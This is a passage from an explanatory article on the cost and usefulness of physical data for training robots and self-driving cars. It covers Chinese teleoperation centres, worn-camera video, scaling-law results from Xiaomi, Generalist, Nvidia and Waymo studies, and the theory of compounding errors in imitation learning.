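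The 200 million yuan building also adds 800 yuan to the cost of each usable hour, if spread over ten years of output at 100 hours a day. That alone is more than Chan's estimate for the full cost, so the centre has to raise its output a good deal or the government has to pay the difference. The robots add less. All 46 would cost about 16 million yuan at the 350,000 yuan that the centre paid for each of its AgiBot machines.

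By November the centre had 40 trainers and was producing more than 20,000 "pieces of usable data" a day, according to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). Pieces are hard to compare with hours. If the daily total were still 100 hours and the trainers worked eight-hour days, each piece would last about 18 seconds, and each hour of usable data would take 3.2 hours of labour, less than before.

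Reports on other centres allow a rough check. Xinhua's *In pics* (2026) covers a site in Cixi, Zhejiang province, and The Business Times covers one in Beijing's Shijingshan district. Figures in the last column are based on an assumed 250 working days a year.

| Centre | Robots | Reported output | Hours per robot per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cixi | 40 | over 30,000 hours a year (capacity) | 3.0 |
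| Wuhan, March 2026 | 46 | about 100 hours a day | 2.2 |
| Shijingshan | 100 | 29,000 hours a year | 1.2 |

Shijingshan produces less data than its operators had led people to expect. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum* reported about four hours of data per robot per day there, which would make 100,000 hours a year. The centre's manager claims that 99% of individual collection tasks pass inspection, so rejected recordings do not explain the shortfall, but idle robots might. When Reuters visited a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, more than 100 humanoids stood in rows while a dozen trainers guided some of them.

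The same explanation may hold for the country as a whole. The Economist reports that training centres may have taken around 13,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If each robot recorded two usable hours of data per working day, together they would produce 6.5 million hours a year, thirteen times the estimated stock. Either most of these robots are not recording much, or the estimates of the stock will soon be badly out of date.

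Pass rates are even harder to compare than hours because they depend on whether failed attempts are counted. At Liuzhou, a novice might need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, and an experienced trainer 50. Fernando Flores, an operator at the San Francisco company Encord, told the Los Angeles Times that he deletes the record whenever he spills the coffee. An inspector who sees only the records left after such deletions will pass nearly all of them, so a 99% pass rate is compatible with many failed attempts.

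### What an hour sells for

Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of robot data, roughly ten times Chan's estimate of the average cost in China. This compares a maximum price with an average cost, but Californian wages and rents must account for some of the difference. Staff at the Chinese centre in Liuzhou told Reuters that they saw no clear path to profit, because the centre is expensive to run and its data sell for little. The state backs about four-fifths of the Chinese centres, so their prices may not reflect what the data cost to produce.

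Human video costs far less than robot data because nobody has to buy or repair a robot. Yang reports for CNN in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that people earn $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, for wearing a camera while they cook or clean. The founder of Objectways, one supplier, says only about half of the submitted footage is usable. At that rate, each usable hour costs $10 to $40 in wages, plus the cost of labelling.

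Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, or about 40 hours from each. At its March rate, the Wuhan centre would need over six years to record that much, or about three years if only half of Micro1's video were usable. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours in two years and eventually to enlist 600,000 people, who would need to contribute fewer than 17 hours each. Rest of World, a technology publication, met a woman in Shandong province who earns 20 yuan an hour for filming her chores. At that rate, 10 million hours would cost 200 million yuan in wages, the same as the price of the Wuhan centre.

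At Chan's estimate, a hundred million hours of teleoperation would cost 50 to 70 billion yuan ($7.5 billion to $10.5 billion). Investors put about $10 billion into robotics in 2026, according to a count quoted in the Los Angeles Times. A university laboratory could not afford such a dataset, and a start-up would struggle to. A large company or a government could pay for it, but nobody knows whether it would work.

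Data for a single application costs much less. Zhang Haiwei, the founder of a motion-capture firm, says in EHangzhou (2026) that such data used to cost a company more than 10 million yuan. The pretrained model π0 needed between 5 and somewhat over 100 hours of demonstrations for a new task, and 100 hours cost at most 70,000 yuan by Chan's estimate. Pretraining accounts for the difference, though someone has to pay for it first.

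Variety is also harder to buy than additional hours of data. In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), robot makers say that the quality of purchased data is uneven and that staged sites lack the complexity of real factories. American wages can be three times those in India or Vietnam, but some of Objectways' American customers pay extra for footage from American homes because the kitchens and even the brooms look different.

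### Why driving data come more cheaply

Driving data are a by-product of driving, so their volume need not rise in line with spending. A driverless taxi also earns fares while it records. Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Assuming each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would log over 30,000 hours daily, about as much as the Cixi centre can produce in a year.

Developers can equip their own fleets with lidar, radar and many cameras, and staff can unload the complete recordings at the depot. Lidar measures distances directly, so engineers can later reconstruct where pedestrians stood. The sensors are expensive, and developers have to pay someone to sit behind the wheel until the car can drive itself safely.

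Customers' cars record less about each moment but reach many more places. Tesla's have cameras and no lidar, so software has to infer distances from the images. The cars also can't upload everything they record. If a car has eight cameras, each producing 5 megabits of compressed video a second, it generates 18 gigabytes an hour, and a million such cars driving for an hour a day would produce 18 million gigabytes daily. A carmaker can instead program the cars to save and upload only short clips of events such as hard braking or a driver overriding the assistance software. The developer then gets only the kinds of events that engineers thought of in advance, and can't recover footage that the cars have already deleted.

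The premise that physical data is expensive therefore holds for robot manipulation but only weakly for ordinary driving, where developers have more hours of data than they can use. They lack data on unusual events, which ordinary traffic produces slowly no matter how much they spend.

### Wear, injury and tedious work

Unlike collecting text, recording a robot's repeated movements wears down the machine. Gears loosen, cables fray and rubber fingertips wear smooth, so the same command produces a slightly different motion in the thousandth recording than in the first. Technicians have to recalibrate an arm after repairing it, or the hand positions in the new recordings won't be consistent with those in the old ones.

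A robot strong enough to lift a crate can also hurt someone standing next to it. In Wuhan, a trainer in sensor gloves mimed pouring from a kettle while the robot beside him poured real water. A data-collection centre can manage such risks with low speeds, barriers and an emergency stop. Recording an ordinary drive adds no danger, but testing an unfinished driving policy on public roads puts people at risk who never agreed to take part.

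The operators' most common complaint is tedium. Flores can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, and says the repetition "can cause some discomfort". People who film at home told the Los Angeles Times (*Why people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies*) that a phone strapped to the head is uncomfortable, that incoming calls interrupt the recording and that companies sometimes reject their videos. If a company pays $10 per hour of accepted footage and rejects half of what a worker films, the worker earns $5 per hour of filming.

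Data collection is moving to places where labour is cheap. Tutor Intelligence, which runs a 100-robot facility in Massachusetts, employs ten of its remote operators in Boston and the rest in Mexico and the Philippines. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers in India wear cameras on the job, and that many fear surveillance, job loss and weak legal protection. Their fear of replacement is reasonable, since one Chinese data supplier persuades reluctant factory owners by telling them that the trained robots will one day work in their factories. Other workers value the income. The woman in Shandong can earn money while caring for her son, and said that nobody had paid her to cook and do laundry before.

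### Recording homes and streets

Robots learn most about homes from real ones, where their cameras also capture medicines, post, children and the layout of the rooms. The Chinese company X Square Robot has trained its models on data from 100 households. Daniel Wang, a customer in Beijing who paid for the visit, told Rest of World that he was comfortable showing such scenes. But one resident's consent does not cover a flatmate, a guest or a child. When a robot is operated remotely, someone also watches the home live. A worker in Mexico, for example, steered a cleaning robot through a home in San Francisco.

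Consent also affects which homes appear in the data. Households that agree to host a recording robot are probably tidier and keener on technology than average, so a policy trained only on their data may do worse in other homes.

Developers of self-driving cars cannot ask every pedestrian for permission to record them. They can blur faces and number plates before storing or sharing the footage, but this makes the data somewhat less useful for training, because a pedestrian's gaze is a clue to whether she has seen the car and is about to cross. Deleting footage early protects people better but removes evidence that investigators might need after a crash. Web data also contain plenty of private material, but somebody had already published it, whereas a robot or a car makes new recordings of people at home or out walking.

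### The data flywheel

Every cost described so far would shrink if robots recorded data while doing paid work. Better data would improve the robots, which would attract more customers and produce more data, a loop roboticists call a data flywheel. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would log 500,000 hours, supposedly all the data that exists worldwide, in about a month.

Goldberg cites Waymo and his own company, Ambi, as working examples. Over four years, Ambi's machines collected 22 years of robot data while sorting over 100 million packages. That is more than 500 packages an hour, of which the machines drop only a few. They therefore succeed more than 99% of the time, and customers can tolerate the failures because a person steps in to help.

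The number of hours overstates how much a policy can learn from such data. A policy that trains on its own successes mostly learns to do what it already does, so dropped parcels and human corrections are more useful than the thousands of routine picks. In parcel sorting, the objects also vary while the task and surroundings stay almost the same. Ambi used what it had learned to move into stacking parcels, a similar skill in the same kind of building.

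The chicken-and-egg problem that Pathak described, in which a robot must be useful before anyone will deploy it, is most severe for general-purpose robots. A staff member at Liuzhou put the humanoids at 20% of a human's speed or output on simple tasks, and few businesses would pay for that. Driving did not have this problem because a car with no autonomy is worth buying, so cars were on the road recording data before the driving policy could do anything.

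Robot companies are trying to reproduce this advantage by having people do the useful work. Wang paid 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit in which X Square's robot spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing, while the housekeeper who came with it did most of the chores. The New York start-up Shift offered free apartment cleaning by people with cameras in their caps and planned to sell the footage to robotics companies. Both schemes record data in real homes before any robot can clean one on its own, but the companies still pay a human for every hour, so collecting more data requires proportionally more spending. That will change only when the robot's own work covers its costs. For household robots, nobody has yet found a first job like parcel sorting that is simple enough to do reliably and valuable enough to sell.

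## What more physical data buys

A company that pays for recordings by the hour needs to know how much another 10,000 hours would improve its robot. Researchers estimate this with a scaling law, which is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates performance to the amount of training data, the size of the network or the amount of computing used for training.

Most scaling laws are power laws. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 announcement from a robotics start-up, gives this one for its robot models:

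$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The horizontal axis of the graph shows $D$, the number of recorded movements used in pretraining. The vertical axis shows $L$, the average gap between the actions the policy predicts and the actions people took, on recordings it never trained on. $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants chosen to fit the results. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$, so it removes the same fraction of the remaining error, whereas in *HumanScale*'s logarithmic curve each doubling removed the same amount. Many researchers add a constant for error that no amount of data can remove. For example, two careful drivers may behave differently at the same junction, and no network can predict both.

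### Prediction error, success and harm

Developers care whether the robot finishes its task, and its success rate doesn't rise in a straight line as prediction error falls. Suppose a gripper has to close within 1 cm of the right spot, and its misses follow a bell curve. If the typical miss (the standard deviation) halves from 4 cm to 2 cm, then 1 cm and 0.5 cm, the success rate rises from 20% to 38%, then 68% and 95%. Each halving of the error adds a different amount to the success rate, and the gains grow at first, then shrink as the rate nears 100%.

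The rate of harm can depart from the curve altogether, because the error is an average over all recorded moments. If a fraction $p$ of those moments are dangerous, then

$$L=(1-p)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,L_{\text{dangerous}}$$

If one moment in 100,000 is dangerous and the policy's error there is 100 times its usual error, those moments contribute only about 0.1% of the average error. The average could fall smoothly by half while the policy got no better at handling danger. Recordings also can't show how a policy's own mistakes change the situations it faces next.

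### Scaling results for robots

To save computing, Xiaomi Robotics ran the scaling experiments for its July 2026 model on only about 20,000 of its more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings. The team pretrained a network with 5 billion adjustable numbers on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. With the two smaller amounts, the error on unfamiliar recordings fell at first and then rose, a sign that the network was overfitting, or learning details of its training recordings that did not apply elsewhere. The error kept falling with the two larger amounts, so 5,000 hours, about seven months of non-stop recording, was too little for a network of this size.

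The team then gave each version the same post-training and tested it on a real robot. The robot did four chores, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms and with objects that were not in the training. The success rate was 26% without pretraining on actions, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. Each percentage point of improvement took about 93 hours over the first 2,500 hours and about 1,700 over the last 10,000.

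As training data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%. If it kept falling at that rate, halving it again would take about ten times as much data, and reaching 1% would take roughly 800 million hours. This is a crude extrapolation from a few robot trials, but it suggests that developers will need recordings of the particular task, as well as more general data, to reach high reliability.

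Xiaomi Robotics concludes that the amount of data limits its model more than the size of the network, because prediction error varied more between datasets than between network sizes. The robot trials support this conclusion less strongly. With all 20,000 hours of data, the 2-billion-parameter network succeeded 61% of the time, the 5-billion 75% and the 10-billion 79%. The smallest network did worse with 20,000 hours than the middle one did with 10,000.

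In a separate test, the team fine-tuned its model and π0.5 on four new tasks, such as refilling a printer with paper, using an average of nine hours of demonstrations per task. Over 40 trials, ten per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 30 times (75%) and π0.5 succeeded 16 times (40%), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two models differ in design, pretraining and fine-tuning method, so the gap can't be attributed to the handheld recordings alone. No published curve covers the remaining 80,000 hours.

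Generalist trained its GEN-0 model on even more data, 270,000 hours of manipulation, and the power law above held after post-training on every task the company measured. Networks with about 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 billion or more kept improving. Real robots also succeeded more often with more pretraining, even with only 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, required the full pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task data.

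In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, with half a million hours of pretraining from devices worn by people and about one hour of robot data per task. It published success rates for three tasks:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

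The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because it comes from comparing a model with an untrained version of itself. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret because, besides adding data, Generalist changed the pretraining, introduced reinforcement learning and human guidance, and altered how the model computes its actions when it runs. Generalist also says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

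Generalist's newest results, in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), measure how quickly a pretrained model learns a task. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten short tasks such as opening jars. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. Prediction error was still falling after eight months of pretraining, but Generalist also changed the network and the algorithms in that time, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from more data.

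Nvidia came closer to a controlled test with its GR00T 2 model. According to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the company raised the share of human video in training from 0 to 100% and measured success over 72 tasks. On the real robot, the success rate rose from 50% to 70%. GR00T 2's full training set includes about 403,000 hours of such video, so adding a very large amount of cheap data cut failures by two-fifths.

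### Scaling results for driving

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, drew on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They trained 84 networks to predict how eight road users, including the Waymo car, would move over the next 11 seconds. The input was five seconds of past movement, along with the road layout and the traffic lights. For each computing budget $C$, they looked for the network size $N$ and the number of examples $D$ that gave the lowest error:

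$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.63},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times as much computing, the best driving network is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These figures describe how to divide a computing budget between network size and data, and estimating how much the error falls requires a separate fit. At a given budget, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because so much driving is uneventful, so a network has to see a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

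The error fell as a power law towards a floor. The researchers think the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and simplified input are more likely causes of this floor than the unpredictability of traffic.

The networks also drove in closed-loop simulation, where failures fell as pretraining compute grew. A 30-second scene counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Waiting too long at an empty junction counted the same as hitting a cyclist, so the failure rate does not measure how often the car did harm.

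Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found less agreement between recordings and simulation. They used up to 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours, to train a network that goes from camera and lidar data to a planned path. On recordings, the distance $Y$ between the planned path and the driver's path (rescaled) followed

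$$Y=0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$$

where $X$ is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the data cuts this error by 12%, and halving the error takes 40 times as much data. From 30,000 hours, that means 1.2 million. At 30,000 hours a day, Waymo's fleet would drive this in about 40 days.

In closed-loop simulation, however, Zheng and colleagues found no power law. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily, while scores for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly. Safety improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The researchers suggest that once the car follows human paths closely, small further corrections rarely affect safety.

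The different ways of scoring may explain much of the conflict. Waymo's failure count mostly measures departures from what a human driver did, which is close to what prediction error measures, so the two would tend to fall together. Zheng and colleagues scored safety separately. The studies also changed different things, as Baniodeh and colleagues increased network size, data and computing together, while Zheng and colleagues varied the data. Neither result is decisive, and Zheng and colleagues had only 100 closed-loop scenes, which they acknowledge did not match the 1,300 open-loop ones.

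The most useful result for developers concerns rare situations. The researchers took two types of scenario that the network handled badly, one of them joining a main road from a side road, and added examples of each while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. Doubling the examples cut the error in those scenarios by 9.7 to 16.9%, and quadrupling them cut it by 22.8 to 32.9%. A 12% cut would take 2 million more ordinary demonstrations by the general formula, but a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen ones did about as much for the situations they covered. These situations were awkward manoeuvres rather than near-crashes, and the gains were in prediction error, so they may not carry over to safety.

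Choosing examples helps so much because ordinary driving consists mostly of keeping to a lane. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Nvidia datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours, then tested them on recordings and by distance between failures in simulation. Keeping to a lane made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. The smallest dataset therefore held about half an hour of lane changes, and the largest about 246 hours. In the larger datasets, bigger networks improved faster with extra data in all three kinds of driving.

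Developers of self-driving cars can also learn from other people's cars. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on the road users a Waymo car had observed, the networks still predicted the Waymo car's own path reasonably well. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. Footage from elsewhere may be less useful per mile, because all the observed cars in this study were driving near a Waymo.

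### Variety and repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separated the effects of variety and volume by varying the numbers of places, objects and demonstrations. A policy's performance with new objects or in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of objects or places it had trained on. Adding demonstrations while keeping those numbers fixed produced no clear power law. For one task, arranging a computer mouse, the researchers predicted that a normalised score of 0.99 would require 1,191 combinations of place and object. That is a long extrapolation from six data points, and the fitted curve assumes that error can keep falling towards zero.

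A standard formula from survey statistics shows why repetition runs out. Suppose a researcher estimates an average by visiting $m$ kitchens and taking $n$ measurements in each. The variance of the estimate (its expected squared error) is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation between kitchens and $\sigma_w^2$ the variation within one. More measurements per kitchen shrink only the second term. If both variations equal 1, then 100 measurements in each of 10 kitchens give a variance of 0.101, and 10 in each of 100 kitchens give 0.011. Both plans use 1,000 measurements, but the second is nine times better. Training a policy is more complicated than estimating an average, but the policy faces the same difficulty, because the hundredth demonstration at one sink tells it little about other sinks.

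This counts against staged data centres and in favour of handheld grippers and head-worn cameras.

### Choosing and weighting recordings

After collecting the data, developers decide how much each part should count. If $\ell_\theta$ is the error on one example and $D_k$ is the data from source $k$, they train the network to minimise

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{D_k}[\ell_\theta]$$

where the weight $w_k$ is the share of training examples drawn from that source. Filtering out a source means setting its weight to zero. In post-training, Xiaomi Robotics drew 85% of its examples from its own robots, whose recordings made up about 72% of the hours, and gave the rest to web images with text, public robot datasets and handheld recordings. It removed stretches in which nothing moved. For the scaling experiments, it used only a varied subset of its own robot data, because it expected the full set to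 cause overfitting.

Baniodeh and colleagues removed duplicates and invalid recordings from Waymo's driving data and left out every mile in which the software had done some of the driving. To label its 100,000 hours of data, Xiaomi Robotics cut them into equal segments and had an existing vision-language model describe what changed in each one, which took about two weeks. Errors in these descriptions go into training unless someone catches them.

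Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and collection methods. On tasks that tested dexterity, the worst dataset gave an error about 5% higher than the best. Combining two of one supplier's collections gave a higher error than using either alone, so adding a source can hurt. Generalist concluded that "data quality and diversity matters more than sheer volume", but it does not give the number of hours in each dataset, so readers can't tell how much quality matters relative to volume.

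### The debate over whether data will solve robotics

In May 2025, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Atlanta ended with a debate on the motion that data will solve robotics and automation. The journal *Science Robotics* published the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), and *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), summarizes the main arguments. The speakers used "model" to mean a mathematical description of a task, such as the equations of motion, rather than a trained network.

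Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Rus accepted that equations work well in controlled settings, but said their assumptions fail elsewhere. A towel, for example, can crumple in endless ways, and a robot would have to measure its folds and friction before any equation could predict how it would move. A learned policy can skip those measurements and go straight from the camera image to a movement that worked in similar cases. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand.

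Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended models and theory. Kaelbling warned that "without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't." The reason is that an equation can hold where nobody has collected data. A car's braking distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction between tyre and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. On a dry road with $\mu=0.7$, a car stops in 14 metres from 50 km/h and 56 metres from 100 km/h. An engineer with data only from slow streets can compute the second figure, while a policy trained on the same data may brake far too late. Billard added that real-world data are scarce, simulations limited and physical tasks endlessly variable, so blindly adding data could produce brittle systems. Park's point was that principles of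 motion and force can also tell researchers which data to collect.

Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured a mixture of data and models. The braking equation illustrates why, because its accuracy depends on the value used for friction. On ice, with $\mu=0.1$, the car needs 98 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and a network trained on pictures of roads may be the best way to recognise the ice. Garg cited shared manipulation tasks in which robots trained on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a model with some physics could have predicted. Tedrake also thought robotics would probably need both data and models, and considered it an open question which should lead.

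Goldberg, who moderated the debate, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but expects it to take too long if companies wait for the data. He would start with "good old-fashioned engineering", in which separate modules estimate positions, plan movements and control motors, using methods that engineers understand and can often guarantee will work. A parcel-sorting robot might use a network to choose where to grip and ordinary geometry to move its arm there. If it drops parcels, engineers can test each module and replace the faulty one. Once the robot is reliable enough to sell, the data flywheel can start. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this argument through Ambi Robotics. He knows only second-hand that Waymo combines methods in this way.

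The newsletter article *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* emphasises how cheap robotics equipment has become. A single research arm used to cost about $30,000, and a complete mobile kit with four arms now costs slightly more. The author, who used to prefer planned, modular systems, now expects data to solve robotics eventually, but also expects developers to need good methods for finding and selecting it.

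### How the 2026 results affect the dispute

Billard's point about scarcity is weaker than it was in 2025. Generalist, Nvidia and Xiaomi have each pretrained on between 100,000 and 500,000 hours of physical recordings, most of them made without a robot. Her point about variability still holds, because performance in new places depends on how many places the data cover.

GEN-1's results are the best evidence for the case for collecting more data, and they weaken the case for Goldberg's plan. If a learned system can fold boxes with 99% success after an hour of robot data, a company may not need a hand-engineered system to get its first robots into paid work. But the results come from Generalist's own tests of a few simple, repetitive tasks, and independent trials in customers' warehouses would be stronger evidence.

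Results with Nvidia's GR00T 2 give some support to combining training data with the kind of structure that Goldberg recommends, such as dividing a job into modules. Nvidia paired GR00T 2 with a second network that divides a job into steps and checks progress. Together they assembled three kinds of toy from scattered parts in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. However, the second network also learned from data, so the result does not support using equations of physics.

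Several impressive results have little bearing on the dispute. GEN-1.5's learning from a single demonstration and Xiaomi's win over π0.5 show that pretraining makes new tasks easier to teach, which both sides could accept. GR00T 2 averaged 95% over 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each, but Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that Nvidia picked those tasks from ones that already exceeded 80% under the same conditions, which guaranteed a high average.

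These robot tests don't resolve Kaelbling's concern about safety-critical uses, because they measured completed tasks rather than injuries or near misses. More pretraining may also add a hazard. GEN-1 sometimes improvises, such as by reaching for a falling object, and Generalist warns that this can be a liability. Catching a falling box would count as a success in a packing test, but the same quick movement could injure a worker reaching for the same box.

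## Why a policy that imitates recordings well can fail when it acts

The scaling laws for robots and cars mostly measure prediction error on recordings in which a person was in control. When the policy takes over, its own actions determine what it senses next, so a small mistake can lead it into situations that no demonstrator recorded. How much this matters depends on how fast such mistakes grow.

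### Two sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift can arise because a policy has to work in a different environment from the one it was trained in. A robot trained in Californian kitchens may have to work in a Japanese one, or a car trained in Phoenix may have to drive in snow. The difference exists before the policy acts, so developers can detect it by testing on recordings from new places, and reduce it by collecting training data in more places.

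The policy's own actions can also take it into situations its training data doesn't cover, even in the kitchen where it was trained. For example, it might nudge a cup towards the edge of a table. Thousands more recordings of the same demonstrator may not help, because a skilled person rarely leaves a cup there.

Let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the mix of situations the demonstrator meets and $d_\pi$ the mix the policy meets. Behaviour cloning reduces the policy's error on $d_{\pi^*}$, but how well the policy works in use depends on its error on $d_\pi$. Developers can't record from $d_\pi$ until they have a policy to run, and $d_\pi$ changes with every round of training.

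### How errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can worsen performance. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step is scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible), and the policy picks a wrong action, on average, in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the demonstrator encounters.

Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the demonstrator would do, so it meets the same situations. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of a mistake at step $t$ in those situations, the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case the policy never recovers, and pays the full cost of 1 for that step and every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Writing $J$ for the expected total cost and adding up the possibilities gives

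$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

A policy that issues ten commands a second for one minute takes $T=600$ steps. If it errs once in a thousand steps, so $\varepsilon=0.001$, it makes 0.6 mistakes a minute on average when errors do not compound, but the bound for compounding errors permits mistakes on up to 360 of the 600 steps.

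The loss reaches 360 steps only if all the risk of a mistake falls at the start. If the risk is the same at every step, the policy has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in the minute and an average loss of about 149 steps, still assuming that the first mistake ruins everything after it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example. Its formula fits a mistake that lasts until a second one cancels it, and gives 126 wrong steps with the same numbers.

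Many physical mistakes are easier to correct. Let $u$ be the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert controls the machine from then on. Ross and colleagues prove that the policy's total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If a good driver needs two seconds to bring a drifting car back to the centre of its lane, $u$ is about 20 steps and the bound falls from 360 to 12. A dropped glass stays broken, so in that case $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left in the task. The smaller bound also holds only if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, which a test on human demonstrations can't measure.

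### Asking the expert afterwards

To train on those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then run it, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The developers add these corrections to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

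If a kart leaves the track in a game, the game can be restarted. On a real road, DAgger would require letting a partly trained policy make mistakes as it drives, and the earliest policies are the worst. Ross and colleagues allow the expert to choose some of the actions in early rounds. This prevents some crashes, but the policy also reaches fewer of the situations that its mistakes lead to. Developers can instead let the policy make its early mistakes in a simulator, if they have one that is realistic enough.

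The corrections are also hard to give. The expert has to specify the right steering angle ten times a second for a car they aren't controlling, without feeling how it responds. Doing the same for a robot hand with 22 joints would be close to impossible.

### When demonstrations alone are enough

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound treats $\varepsilon$ as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how much data it takes to make the error small, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They considered the chance that the policy and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a whole run. This chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the policy's shortfall in reward is at most

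$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward that a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $1-\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee holds.

This formula does not include the length of the task. If the only reward is one point for finishing, a ten-minute task needs no more demonstrations than a one-minute task of equal complexity. If each step can earn a point, then $R=T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. This is consistent with the older bound, because a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the right policy. As a result, $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/(nT)$, and $T^2\varepsilon$ becomes $T/n$.

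The proof requires training on log-probabilities, as language models are trained, and a network that uses the same adjustable numbers at every step. Both are normal practice. It also requires one of the candidate policies to match the demonstrator exactly. Foster and colleagues show that, under these conditions, even corrections from an expert cannot, in general, improve the guarantee. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between policy and expert did not grow as tasks got longer.

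Robot demonstrations may not meet these assumptions. An operator may see the table from an angle that the robot's cameras lack, so no policy could reproduce her choices exactly. People also act differently in the same situation. Foster and colleagues find that when the expert acts partly at random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $T^2$.

Motor commands create a further difficulty. A language model can choose exactly the word that a writer chose, but a driving policy will practically never output exactly the same steering angle as a driver. The useful question is whether small deviations die out or grow. Suppose each command adds a fresh error $\varepsilon$, and the machine and policy together multiply the existing deviation $e_t$ by a factor $\lambda$ at every step:

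$$e_{t+1}=\lambda e_t+\varepsilon$$

If each step adds a new error of 0.1 mm, the deviation after 100 steps is about 1 mm with $\lambda=0.9$, 1 cm with $\lambda=1$ and 26 cm with $\lambda=1.05$.

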